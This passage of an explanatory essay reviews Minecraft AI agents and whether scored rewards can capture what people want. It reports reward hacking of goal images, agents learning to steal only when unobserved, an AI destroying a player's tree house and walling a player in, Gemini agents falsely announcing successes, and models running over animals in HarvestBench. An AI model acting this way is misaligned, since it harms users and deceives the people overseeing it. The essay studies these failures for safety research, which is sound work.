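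STEVE-1 accepts written instructions through a second, smaller network that turns a sentence into numbers like those MineCLIP produces for a matching clip. The researchers paired 2,000 instructions with clips by hand, covering less than half an hour of play, and added 8,000 instructions written by a language model.

The trained policy often ignored its goal and did what players usually do in the same situation. That is a natural result of imitation, since the picture on the screen often predicts the next action well without any goal. The researchers corrected it by running the network with and without the goal and exaggerating the difference:

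score = (1 + λ) × (score with the goal) − λ × (score without it)

The scores are essentially logarithms of probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose the agent is choosing between striking and walking. It would strike with a probability of 30% without a goal and 60% with the goal "chop a tree". With λ = 2, the formula raises the probability of striking to about 95%.

Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Eleven of the 13 were simple tasks an agent can do within two and a half minutes, such as chopping a tree or digging a hole. On longer crafting and building tasks, STEVE-1 did much better when given several instructions in turn. The researchers measured some results by item counts and distance travelled, and others by MineCLIP's comparison of the goal with what the agent saw. MineCLIP also supplied the goals, so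 the second kind of measurement could miss any mistake that MineCLIP makes consistently.

### Pan-1: later frames as goals

STEVE-1 added goals to a model that had already learned to play. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan-1, a 4-billion-parameter model that learns about goals from the beginning. Each goal is a single frame from later in the same video.

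Pantograph first trains Pan-1 on online videos to predict how likely the player is to reach a goal frame, and what the next frame will look like if the player is heading for it. Both predictions can be learned from the frames alone, so unlike VPT, Pan-1 doesn't need estimates of the players' key presses at this stage. It then learns which controls to use from a smaller set of recordings that include actions.

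An agent that can accurately estimate its chance of finishing a wall from any position doesn't have to plan the whole wall at once. It only has to choose an action at each step that improves that chance.

The chance also depends on the player. An experienced builder will probably finish a half-built wall, but a player running from a monster probably won't. Pantograph therefore wants the model to infer the player's skill and habits from earlier video, so that one model can make estimates for very different players.

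| | STEVE-1 | Pan-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings for learning about goals | About 750 hours, with actions | About 500,000 hours of video, plus a smaller set with actions |
| Form of the goal | 16 frames or a sentence, turned into MineCLIP's numbers | One frame |
| What training teaches first | The player's next action | The chance of reaching the goal, and the next frame |
| Written instructions | Yes | Not yet |

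Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, gave the figure of 500,000 hours in an online discussion of the model. The difference in data is smaller than it looks in the table, because STEVE-1 started from VPT, which had already been trained on about 70,000 hours.

According to Pantograph, Pan-1 can fight monsters, search for particular objects, complete difficult jumping courses and build structures shown in a picture. Its test goals include filling a gap in a village wall, adding a wooden floor to a house and hoeing three blocks of soil. The model hadn't trained specifically on any of these goals, and Alex says the team invented test environments after training had finished. Alex also says Pan-1 is much less consistent than ordinary scripted game characters, though it can behave in more varied ways. A script would therefore still be better for a game designer who needs a character to do one thing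 every time.

In both systems, the recorded players determine what the agent practises, and the user picks a goal only later. Alex says that nobody has to select good goal frames, because even if many are uninteresting, there are enough difficult ones to learn from. But the recordings favour some activities over others. People post videos of castles and battles more often than of an uneventful night in a sealed hole, and the agent gets little practice at anything they rarely record.

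Hindsight relabelling also counts every outcome as a success. If a player walks into lava, the screen showing the player on fire is as valid a goal as a finished house, and the steps leading to it are a successful example. The agent learns how to reach both, so it relies on the user to ask for the right one.

### What a picture leaves open

A goal image is easy to supply, but it doesn't show which of its details matter. An image of a cobblestone wall at noon also shows the weather, some grass and perhaps a sheep, though the user probably wants only the wall. An agent that tries to match the whole image might wait for noon or look for a sheep.

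One of Pantograph's goals is to get out of the snow, but a picture of green grass could mean this particular meadow or anywhere without snow. Another is to harvest a crop and replant it. A picture of the finished field would show young plants, but so would a picture of a field planted for the first time, and it may not show whether the agent kept the harvest. A picture also leaves out whatever is behind the camera or a wall, and everything that happened on the way. The final picture could look the same even if the agent used up the player's diamonds or let a villager die.

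Pantograph discusses reward hacking in its account of Pan-1, and a goal picture gives an agent plenty of opportunity for it. If the picture showed a cobblestone wall from so close that it filled most of the screen, an agent could get nearly the same view by placing one block of cobblestone directly in front of its face. Players rarely do this, so an agent that imitates them probably wouldn't either, but one that practised making its view match the picture might discover it quickly.

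STEVE-1's 16-frame clips reduce one kind of ambiguity because they can show a player chopping a tree, not just standing next to it. They cover less than a second, so they can't show how to carry out a longer task. A sentence can make clear that only the wall matters, but it can't easily describe what the wall should look like.

Matthews and colleagues specify goals with conditions that a program can check, rather than with pictures. Their agents play Craftax, an extended version of Crafter with elements of NetHack. Craftax generates a new world for every episode, so an agent would never see exactly the same picture again. The researchers also want goals that many different situations can satisfy. They wrote 512 conditions, such as having five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace or reaching a certain dungeon level.

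With a fixed list of goals, a program can check every step against every goal, so the agent also learns how to find a furnace from a walk that passes one on the way to a tree. The researchers designed a network that estimates the value of each action for all 512 goals at once. Training this way was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times as fast as the more obvious method of making 512 copies of each recording.

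The network did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than an ordinary network on easy ones, because it has to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. The researchers then used it to help train a second network that receives the current goal as input, and the combination did well on both easy and hard goals. The method removes much of the ambiguity of goals given as pictures, but the researchers must again choose the goals, and the agent can learn from something it happens to do only if that was on their list.

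### Paying for surprise

An agent can also explore without a list of goals if it earns a reward for novelty. The simplest version rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited, for example by dividing a bonus by the square root of the number of visits. The LessWrong team used this kind of reward in Minecraft, giving the agent a reward of 2 for first entering an area and no reward for later visits.

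To count visits, the designer has to decide which states count as the same. Two Minecraft images are almost never identical, so without some grouping almost every step would count as new. The choice of grouping still reflects the designer's intentions, because it affects what the agent learns. The agent learns to travel if the designer groups states by location, and to collect things if the designer groups them by inventory. Grouping by inventory also makes the reward more like a list of milestones.

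The other common version rewards prediction error. While the agent plays, a network predicts what it will see next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is wrong:

r = r_task + β‖ŷ − y‖²

Here y is a list of numbers summarising the next picture, ŷ is the prediction of that list, and β sets the weight of the surprise reward relative to the task reward. As the agent becomes familiar with a cave, the network's predictions improve and the surprise reward shrinks, which encourages the agent to go somewhere else.

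This fails when a scene is unpredictable but pointless. Researchers often use the example of a television showing random static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. In Minecraft, flickering fire or a pen full of wandering chickens could have a similar effect. If the prediction error there stays at 0.5, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 5 if it watches forever. If completing the task earns only 1, the agent gets more reward from watching than from completing the task.

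One remedy is to leave irrelevant details out of the summary y, though a network then has to learn which details are irrelevant. Another is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their error. Static then earns no reward, because the predictions never improve. Kanitscheider and colleagues similarly chose practice items by changes in the success rate.

In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested GLANCE, a system that gives vision-language models a prediction-error reward. Before each action, the model writes down what it expects to happen, such as a box ending up in the same row as its target. A small network converts the model's internal representation of that prediction into the numerical form used for images, so that it can be compared with the actual result. The agent gets a larger reward when the prediction was wrong.

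They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five tasks: two grid puzzles, finding objects in indoor scenes, controlling a robot arm, and writing code to reproduce a drawing. None of these is Minecraft. In the table, "judge" means that another language model also rewarded the quality of the agent's reasoning. The overall score averages the success rates on four tasks and a similarity score for the drawings.

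| Training | Sokoban puzzle | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rewards | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Simple rewards and curiosity | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Rewards including the judge | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Rewards including the judge, and curiosity | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The curiosity reward helped most where the existing method was weakest. With a different training algorithm, it raised the success rate with the robot arm from 0.25 to 0.66. The reward worked best when its weight, β, was between 0.1 and 0.3, while a weight of 0.5 distracted the agent from its task.

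Li and colleagues suggest that curiosity can replace the judge's feedback on reasoning, but this looks optimistic given their control experiment. When they removed that feedback from the more elaborate training method, its Sokoban score fell from 0.79 to 0.63, and adding curiosity raised it only to 0.67. Curiosity helped here, but the agent still needed a reward for the task and benefited a lot from the judge's feedback.

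GLANCE also had the opposite problem to the static, because its small translating network learned so quickly that the surprise disappeared before the agent had explored enough. The researchers therefore reset this network to random values whenever its error stopped changing. Familiar scenes became surprising again, and the agent's success rate rose after the resets. This works well as a training method, but it also shows how loosely the reward is tied to anything in the game, since the agent earned more for seeing the same puzzle again just because the network had been reset.

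A novelty reward can't distinguish useful discoveries from harmful ones, so an agent could be rewarded for burning down a village if it had never done so before. In *Continuously Evolving Rewards in an Open-Ended Environment*, Bailey (2024) objects that under these methods an agent may give up a behavior that works because the results are no longer surprising. Bailey adds that putting exploration above everything else is itself the designer's decision, and may not suit an agent that has only one life to learn in.

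### Voyager: a language model picks the next task

Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets its tasks from GPT-4. GPT-4 receives a text description of the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and hunger, and lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed. It then generates a next task that should be new but not too hard. An agent with a wooden pickaxe and some stone nearby might get the task of making a stone pickaxe.

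GPT-4 then writes a program for the task using the Mineflayer library. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 receives any error messages and the new game state. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, explains what went wrong so the first can revise the program. Once the task is complete, Voyager saves the program in its own library, where later programs can use it. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

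Voyager works by trial and error and receives a verdict at the end, as in reinforcement learning, but it involves no reward training. The verdict never becomes part of a return, and nothing adjusts GPT-4's parameters to make successful actions more likely. Only the lists of tasks and the library of programs change, so deleting them would return Voyager to its starting state.

Voyager doesn't need millions of attempts, because GPT-4 can already outline roughly how to make a pickaxe. Training also can't gradually teach the agent to exploit the judge. But a mistaken verdict can still put a faulty program in the library or make Voyager repeat a task it has finished. Voyager's developers report that the judge sometimes failed to count string from a spider as evidence that the agent had killed one.

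Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about three times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order cut the number of items by 93%, probably because many tasks came before the agent had the tools for them. Removing the judge cut the number by 73%. GPT-4 sometimes chose tasks that called for items Minecraft didn't have at the time, such as a copper sword.

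The version of GPT-4 that Voyager used couldn't process images. It could check the inventory for a pickaxe but couldn't tell whether a house looked right. When the agent built a house and a Nether portal, people judged the results instead, as they did for building in BASALT.

In Voyager, GPT-4 chose each task, but the developers set the overall aim, which was to discover as many different things as possible. This instruction is a novelty reward expressed in words, and it gives the agent little reason to spend a week improving one house. GPT-4 presumably learned which tasks make sensible next steps from the many guides and discussions that players have written, so players' habits influence Voyager too.

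Faldor and colleagues instead gave the Gemini agents one definite goal, but no built-in task selection or skill library. The agents made stone tools after 6 minutes and iron tools after 14, in much the same order that Voyager would aim for. They made these tools to help kill the dragon, while Voyager counted every new item as an achievement in itself. The Gemini arrangement is better for a person who wants something particular done, since the agent's choices serve a goal that the person stated.

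### Rewards that change under selection

GPT-4 can change Voyager's tasks but not its instructions. Bailey goes further and lets simulated creatures, called Ents, change their own reward function over generations. The aim is to model living things, whose goals nobody wrote down and whose surroundings keep changing. An agent with a fixed reward can find new ways to earn it when conditions change, but it can't stop pursuing a goal that has become harmful.

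The Ents live in a simulated 20-by-20-metre space with plants that grow in the light. Moving, growing and resting all use energy, so an Ent that doesn't eat starves. It can eat plants, other Ents or "cakes" made from fruit, and it can exchange several kinds of goods and services with other Ents. When two Ents touch and one of them has grown enough and stored enough energy, they produce a child. A child starts with enough energy for about ten seconds, or 5% of the maximum lifespan.

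Ents learn by reinforcement learning, and their reward has several parts, each with its own coefficient. A child inherits its mother's coefficients and her expectation of how much reward each part should bring over time. If the child becomes a mother, it updates both from its own experience and passes them on, so the coefficients, unlike genes, can carry something an Ent has learned during its life. Bailey calls this process RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation).

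Selection doesn't require a reward for survival, because only surviving Ents have children. Suppose two families start out the same size. One shrinks by 10% each generation because its rewards lead it to waste energy, while the other grows by 10%. After ten generations, the second family will be more than seven times as large as the first.

In the experiments, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that its original rewards encouraged, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately when new objects appeared in its world. The rewards changed without outside correction. This is an advantage over the fixed reward schedules that designers write for Minecraft, where a badly chosen reward stays in force until a person notices the problem.

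Bailey does not claim that the process finds the best possible reward function. Evolution in nature often gets stuck with solutions that are only good enough, and it may be impossible to write down a measure of success for a whole population. The simulation is also much simpler than Minecraft, and Ents can choose only from a fixed set of actions.

Selection replaces part of the designer's work, but the designer still decides what it favours. Bailey chose the energy costs, the conditions for having children and the kinds of reward that an Ent could have. Minecraft players don't have children, so anyone using this method there would have to decide which agents pass on their rewards. Choosing the agents that stay alive longest might well produce descendants that hide in sealed holes, while choosing those with the best houses would require someone to judge the houses.

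## Whether a scored objective can capture what people want from the game

People who worry about advanced AI have used Minecraft to ask whether any reward can capture everything a person wants. If none can, it matters a lot how the agent treats what the reward leaves out.

### Alexander's question

In 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, about a hypothetical AI that plays Minecraft. It trains on rewards for accomplishments such as getting diamonds or killing dragons, until it plays at least as well as a person. Alexander asked whether it would single-mindedly pursue whichever accomplishment came next on the list, or acquire drives for food, good tools and experience points because these had usually helped. The transcript came out in 2023.

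The question draws on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, yet people mostly want things like food and company. Yudkowsky attributes this to our ancestors not knowing what led to descendants. A mutation can more easily produce an animal that dislikes rotten food than one that wants descendants and understands how rotten food affects its chances of having them.

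Yudkowsky, who said he had never played Minecraft, sketched a design for an AI that could only play that game. It resembled AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top Go professionals. One network generates candidate actions, another estimates how promising a situation is, and a search uses both to compare possible sequences of actions. The designers would still have to choose the loss, a number that training lowers, which works like a reward with the sign reversed. He thought choosing it would be a substantial part of the project unless Minecraft had a simple points system.

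One suggestion is to have code detect the usual accomplishments and reward each only once, as MineRL does. Alternatively, the system could first learn to predict the game, then learn to predict which accomplishments people find interesting.

Yudkowsky expected the result to be closer to single-minded pursuit. If the value network assigned value to a full stomach for its own sake, the agent would sometimes miss an accomplishment as a result, and training would weaken the preference. The search also favours single-minded pursuit, since it looks explicitly for actions that lead to valuable outcomes. He also expected flaws, because a search that runs on a learned model of the game might favour plans that seem to work only because the model is wrong about what kills a dragon. Training would correct such errors only if they came up in practice.

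The agents trained so far don't settle the question. VPT rarely placed torches even though it received reward for doing so, and the LessWrong team's item collector never learned to eat. This could mean that the agents had no separate drives, or just that they hadn't learned enough. The same team claims that one of its agents had a goal of its own, but that agent may also just not have learned enough.

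A better experiment would let an agent get the reward without its usual habit. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for finding diamonds and has learned to make an iron pickaxe every time to mine them. Researchers then place it next to a chest with a diamond inside. An agent that pursues diamonds would open the chest, while one with a drive for tools would make a pickaxe first. The tests of DreamerV3 and VPT couldn't show this difference because they used the same kind of world as the training, where both agents would behave almost identically.

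Alexander's original version included teammates who communicate by text. Yudkowsky asked to leave this out because there was so little training data. He added that an AI able to discuss its Minecraft strategies with human players would be a huge advance for alignment research, because people could see what it was planning.

The four Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon came fairly close. Faldor and colleagues report that the agents exchanged 229 messages and started dividing up the work after ten minutes. But the agents were talking to copies of themselves. The language model that wrote the messages also chose the strategy, so nobody had to connect it to a separately trained player.

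The messages also weren't always true. One agent announced a success that hadn't happened and withdrew the claim two minutes later. Another burned to death and one second later reported coming back with twelve blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction. A commenter on the 2023 transcript had thought it plausible that an AI's statements would match its play, but was much less sure that they would reveal its reasoning. The chat is decent evidence that the statements match the play, but is little evidence about the reasoning.

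### Five conditions for training on a score

Yudkowsky then considered an AI with general, human-level intelligence. He thought that training it on Minecraft accomplishments could possibly work, under these conditions:

- The situations in which people use the AI match the ones it trained in.
- Nothing it does during training can kill its operators or damage the larger system.
- The environment keeps behaving in the same way.
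- The loss specifies everything the designers want.
- The AI's general intelligence doesn't exceed the human level.

He says AI alignment is difficult because no known task both meets these conditions and would protect the world from other, dangerous AIs.

**Matching situations.** If an agent only plays Minecraft alone, the situations it trains in nearly match those it meets later, because the same program generates an endless supply of similar worlds. That changes if it practises alone and then joins a server full of people. Outside games, a mismatch is normal, because nobody can simulate every place an agent might work. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot starting work in a care home, where people have their own expectations about where to walk and when anyone may change the television channel.

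The Gemini players could die hundreds of times without lasting harm, and after a failure the server restarted from its latest save. This safety came partly from Minecraft and partly from the researchers' restrictions, which let the agents' in-game programs control only their own characters and prevented them from starting processes or writing files. On a shared server, a burnt house is a real loss to the person who built it. And a care robot can't learn to move safely among residents through hundreds of collisions with them.

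The rules of any one version of Minecraft stay fixed, but the other players respond to what the agent does, so the environment isn't stable. If an agent keeps emptying chests, people will hide their chests or set traps, and the game will no longer be the one the agent learned to play. The same is true of almost any job that involves people.

Minecraft does not provide a complete loss, meaning one that covers everything the designer wants. A check for a diamond is complete only if the designer wants a diamond and nothing else. A designer who also wants the neighbour's roof left alone has to include that, along with everything else the agent could damage on the way. BASALT's organisers had people judge the results instead, but the judges could consider only what the videos showed. Yudkowsky thinks this problem is general, and that nearly all the difficulties of aligning AI as people now build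 it come from being unable to compute the loss they really want or unable to train the AI where they need it to work.

**Limited intelligence.** Alexander opened the conversation with a worry that helps explain this condition. A child punished for stealing may learn not to steal, or only not to get caught. An AI that learned only to avoid being caught behaves well as long as somebody can catch it, so its training record looks fine. Yudkowsky agreed that this would probably go wrong, along with several other things.

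Suppose a Minecraft agent earns 1 point for taking iron from someone's chest and loses 5 if the owner reports it. If the probability of being reported is p, a theft is worth 1 − 5p points on average, which is positive when p is below 20%. A clumsy agent is reported more often than that, so it learns to leave chests alone. With the same reward, an agent that is good at telling when the owner is away learns to steal then.

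Yudkowsky described when such training could succeed, but it would not necessarily fail in other cases. Before language models are used in a game, they have already been trained on a great deal of text about what people like and dislike, and some of what they learned might cover preferences that the score leaves out.

### Wood from the tree house

Yonatan Cale, who takes part in online discussions of AI alignment, has proposed using Minecraft to test whether a scored objective can capture what people want. Minecraft has no win condition, so an agent can play very well and still do things nobody wants. It isn't clear what a skilled but misaligned player would be in chess, where the only goal is to win.

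Cale mentions two incidents with language models. A player asked for wood, and the AI chopped down the player's tree house because it was made of wood. Another player asked for help staying safe, and the AI tried to wall the player in.

A simple reward would favour taking wood from the tree house. Suppose the agent can get the wood there in 200 steps or from a forest in 800, and the success check gives a reward of 1 when the wood is in its inventory. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, the discounted reward is 0.55 for the tree house and 0.09 for the forest. A penalty of 0.84 for cutting down the tree house would be just enough to make the forest the better choice. A person playing Minecraft for the first time knows what to leave alone without being told, but the designer would need similar penalties for fences, crops and pets, and would have to switch them off whenever a player wanted an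 old tree house removed.

Cale's test has three parts:

1. Start with an AI that has been through some alignment technique outside Minecraft. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer.
2. Train it in Minecraft only on objective outcomes, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one area. Leave out anything that depends on human taste, such as whether a waterfall is pretty or whether other players are having fun.
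3. Let it play with people, and see whether the server is still fun or whether a request for gold leads it to wreck everything else.

If the AI respects the tree house, its restraint must come from something other than the Minecraft training, which didn't reward it. Cale isn't optimistic about RLHF but would rather test it than argue about it. Ideally, the AI being tested would be far better at the game than any person, perhaps controlling a thousand characters at once, because techniques that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones.

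### The replies to Cale

Esben Kran, of the AI safety organisation Apart Research, suggested measuring, among other things, whether the agent stays inside a permitted area, keeps villagers safe, explains its actions truthfully and leaves other players' chests alone. Cale objected to the permitted area, arguing that staying inside a boundary the designer has written down is one more rule of the game, like avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man, and that an agent can follow it without understanding what anyone cares about. Kran replied that much of today's practical safety work is like this, such as keeping a chatbot from giving out drug recipes.

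Cale seems right that a written boundary can't show whether an agent understands people. But it would be useful to know that an agent stays within such a boundary, and many people would accept that much from a robot.

They also disagreed about how much anyone can learn by watching. Kran thought researchers would need to examine the model's internal workings or its written reasoning. Cale answered that anyone can see whether the tree house is still standing. That is true, but they can't tell from this whether the agent spared the house because it cares about the player or because the player was nearby. Leaving the agent alone with the house could help distinguish the two, provided it doesn't realise that the game is still recording.

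One of BASALT's organisers questioned the distinction between skill and alignment. Somebody has to tell the AI what to do, and AI systems at the time needed Minecraft-specific training before they could do it. For BASALT, that training would have included human feedback, which Cale wanted to exclude. The obstacle is smaller now because the Gemini agents needed no reward training in the game, so researchers could run a version of Cale's test without that training.

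Another commenter suspected that the incidents had more to do with poor perception than with bad values. Many Minecraft agents act through commands that fetch the nearest wood without the agent looking at it, so the agent may not know that the wood is part of a house. The commenter expected fewer accidents if the models played through the ordinary screen and controls. This is probably the strongest objection to the anecdotes, and researchers could easily test it by telling the agent which logs belong to a building and seeing whether it still cuts them.

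The discussion raised two more difficulties. First, language models have probably read plenty about good and bad manners in Minecraft, so success there might not carry over to an unfamiliar setting. One reply was that failure would still be informative, since a model that misbehaves in a familiar game will probably do worse in an unfamiliar one. Second, the models know Minecraft is a game, and being a bit of a jerk is sometimes part of the fun. Cale answered that companies are selling these systems as assistants, so people may reasonably expect them to behave like assistants.

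### Unwritten rules on shared servers

A commenter on the conversation between Alexander and Yudkowsky described Minecraft norms that no success check covers. It's usually fine to take some things from a neighbour's chest, but not everything. On servers that allow fighting, it can be fine to ambush someone and take their belongings occasionally, but not all the time.

These rules are hard to code because the limits depend on the situation. Taking ten of another player's 200 iron ingots is borrowing, but taking a new player's only three might end a friendship. The limits also depend on what the two players did last week and vary between servers.

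The commenter's standard for a good agent was that it does useful things without the other players voting to ban it. This would be a good evaluation, since the people affected by the agent judge it, but a poor training reward, because a ban comes only once, long after the actions that caused it. A ban also depends on what the players notice, so the agent could learn to steal when nobody is around.

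### Learning a rule from other people's reactions

NormGym tests whether an AI can work out a community's rules from how its members react. It takes place in small grid worlds laid out as cafés, shops and the like. A newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and shares the space with five to nine scripted characters with their own goals. The community has one hidden rule. It might forbid a certain exit, require people to move in a set rhythm, make them queue in a zigzag, or reserve some seats for people with one shirt colour. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't rely on manners learned in training.

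Breaking the rule is always physically possible. Anyone who does so gets a red cross for one step, which everybody can see. The newcomer's reward at each step is

R = R_task − λω

where ω is 1 if it has just broken the rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. After 200 steps, the model keeps its final belief about the rule and tries new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks it.

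The best language model finished the task without any violations in 55.3% of test episodes. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes changed their behaviour after being penalised themselves, but learned little from seeing others penalised. Further training barely improved this. On a Minecraft server, such a model would have to break each rule itself, and annoy other players, to learn it.

A real server would also be harder because a player who finds an empty chest the next morning may blame the wrong person or say nothing, whereas in NormGym every violation gets an immediate, public and correct penalty. If the reward used the same formula, ω would be 0 for a theft that nobody traced, and the agent would keep the profit.

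### Paying to avoid harm

NormGym's arbitrary rules leave out the case Cale cares about, where the AI should already know better. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a farming game in which a language model controls two tractors harvesting corn. When something blocks the way, the model can drive over it, swerve or take a long detour. Hitting a rock uses 10 units of fuel and swerving usually uses 2, but running over an animal uses none. The tractors have enough fuel to harvest everything without hitting any animals.

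The researchers gave nine models one of two briefings. In both, they told the crew that its score depended on the harvest and teamwork. In one, they added morality as a third factor, without defining it, and asked the model to behave as a moral agent should.

With the moral briefing, models ran over the animal in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). Five of the six models counted as reasoning models were below 6% with the briefing, while all six were above 84% without it. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks under the moral briefing, so poor steering doesn't explain the deaths. Killing animals wasn't necessary for a good harvest either, since GPT-5.6 Terra brought in the most corn and killed only three.

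The effect of the moral briefing was also fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Filler text of the same length made no difference.

The condition without moral instructions resembles Cale's test in combining general training in good behaviour, an objective goal, and something the goal doesn't mention. The result is discouraging, but this isn't a clean test. The game explicitly offered the models the option to flatten things for free each time, which might have suggested that doing so was acceptable. The models may also have treated the animals as pieces in a game, although they were asked in both briefings to act as though the consequences were real.

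With the tree house, the agent must also notice the harm before it can decide to avoid it. HarvestBench identifies the animal and states what the agent must give up to spare it. In another test by some of the same researchers, models booked trips for travellers and had to notice harm to animals without being told to look for it. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at noticing harm and the worst at making the sacrifice. A player with a tree house needs an agent that does both, but a model can apparently be good at one and bad at the other.

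Text adventures show a similar conflict between points and conduct. Of the language-model agents in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the plain one scored the most points and committed the most ethical violations. A short instruction to behave well reduced the violations and left the score about the same. The model was Llama 2 7B, which is small and old, so current systems may behave differently. But the result is consistent with the HarvestBench finding that much of the harm wasn't needed to score well.

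### An assistant that has to guess the goal

The closest experiment in a version of Minecraft is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help someone build a house in a simplified world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The person can see the plan but the assistant can't. Both receive the same reward, 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one, so the assistant has a reason to find out what the person wants.

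The system is much like the one Yudkowsky sketched, with networks for actions and values and a search that uses both. It also predicts the hidden plan and the person's next moves. The table shows how assistants performed when paired with a simulated builder that the researchers designed to play like a person.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
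|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | — |
| Trained to predict human builders | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

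This assistant loses a point for breaking a correct block, which discourages it from disturbing the player's existing work. But the penalty protects only what is in the plan, and the training program had the whole plan, so it could score every block. The method is meant for an assistant that isn't given the person's goal, but designers must still be able to write down, for training, the sort of thing people want.

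Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and warned that this could be dangerous. Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks and the person would place 60 of them. The shared reward totals 100 whoever places the blocks, but the individual reward gives the assistant 40 if it cooperates and up to 100 if it stops the person from building, for example by walling them in. The researchers don't report that this happened, but such a reward could lead to Cale's second incident.

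### No count of damage in Minecraft itself

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted what an agent in Minecraft does to other players' buildings or belongings. The Gemini run couldn't have measured this, because its four agents were the only players on the server. A fifth agent watched for cheating and found none, but there were no other players who could object to what the four did.

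*MineNPC-Task* (2026) tests language models as helpers for a human player, with requests such as harvesting oak logs. It uses the inventory, equipment, position, nearby blocks and creatures, and recent chat to decide whether a task is complete. These records could show that a tree house was missing, but only if someone wrote a check for it. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* planned to study alignment in an open-source engine similar to Minecraft, focusing on whether agents let people correct them or shut them down. Its description covers early preparations and reports no results.

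The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could put a tree house near the agent and a forest further away, ask the agent for wood, and compare the tree house before and after. Varying the distance to the forest would show how far the agent is willing to walk to spare the tree house. Labelling the logs as part of a house would show whether an agent that took them had failed to recognise the house or had disregarded it. Repeating the request with the owner offline would show whether the agent had learned to respect the house or only to avoid getting caught.
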